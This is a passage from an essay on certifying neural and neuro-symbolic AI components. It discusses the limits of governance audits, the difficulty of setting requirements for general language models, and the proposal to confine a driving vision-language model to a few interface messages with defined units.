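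Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, criticise governance frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 because auditors who follow them confirm that a company has procedures for managing risk, but not that its network's decisions are correct. This criticism applies less to the engineering standards, because an assurance case must include results about the learned part itself. Guo and colleagues recommend explicit rules and symbols that auditors can check, though reasoning shortcuts can make these misleading.

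### General models in narrow roles

A more serious objection is that engineers developed these methods for narrow components with defined inputs and operating conditions. They can set a target for a car's perception component because they can count pedestrians and how many it misses. A language model may receive any text and do thousands of jobs, so nobody can list its requirements or decide which texts would make a representative test. Under TR 5469 it would probably fall into Class III. The standards bodies plan to deal with generative AI and reinforcement learning later, which suggests that they see the difficulty too.

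Zheng and colleagues reply that engineers should certify the whole system and give the general model a restricted role in it. Waymo's vision-language model, for example, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. If engineers allow such a model to send only three messages ("nothing unusual", "slow down" and "stop"), they can write a requirement for each and count the errors. If the rest of the car acts only on "slow down" and "stop", the model can never make the car go faster. It can still miss the fire or stop the car needlessly on a motorway, so both errors need a target, but neither target depends on what else the model can do.

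Zheng and colleagues would have the interface define units, coordinate systems and how long a message remains valid, as well as the list of messages. If the planner treated a distance of 30 feet as 30 metres, the error would be dangerous because the obstacle would be only 9 metres away.

This reply works best when a few messages are enough. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods are only partly sufficient even for testing the neural and symbolic parts of a combined system separately, and that some designs need new methods. ISO and IEC recognise that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions. Developers who want a language model to write whole plans or advise people freely can't reduce its output to three messages. For such output, engineers still have no agreed way to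 define a failure, let alone count a thousand or a million trials without one.
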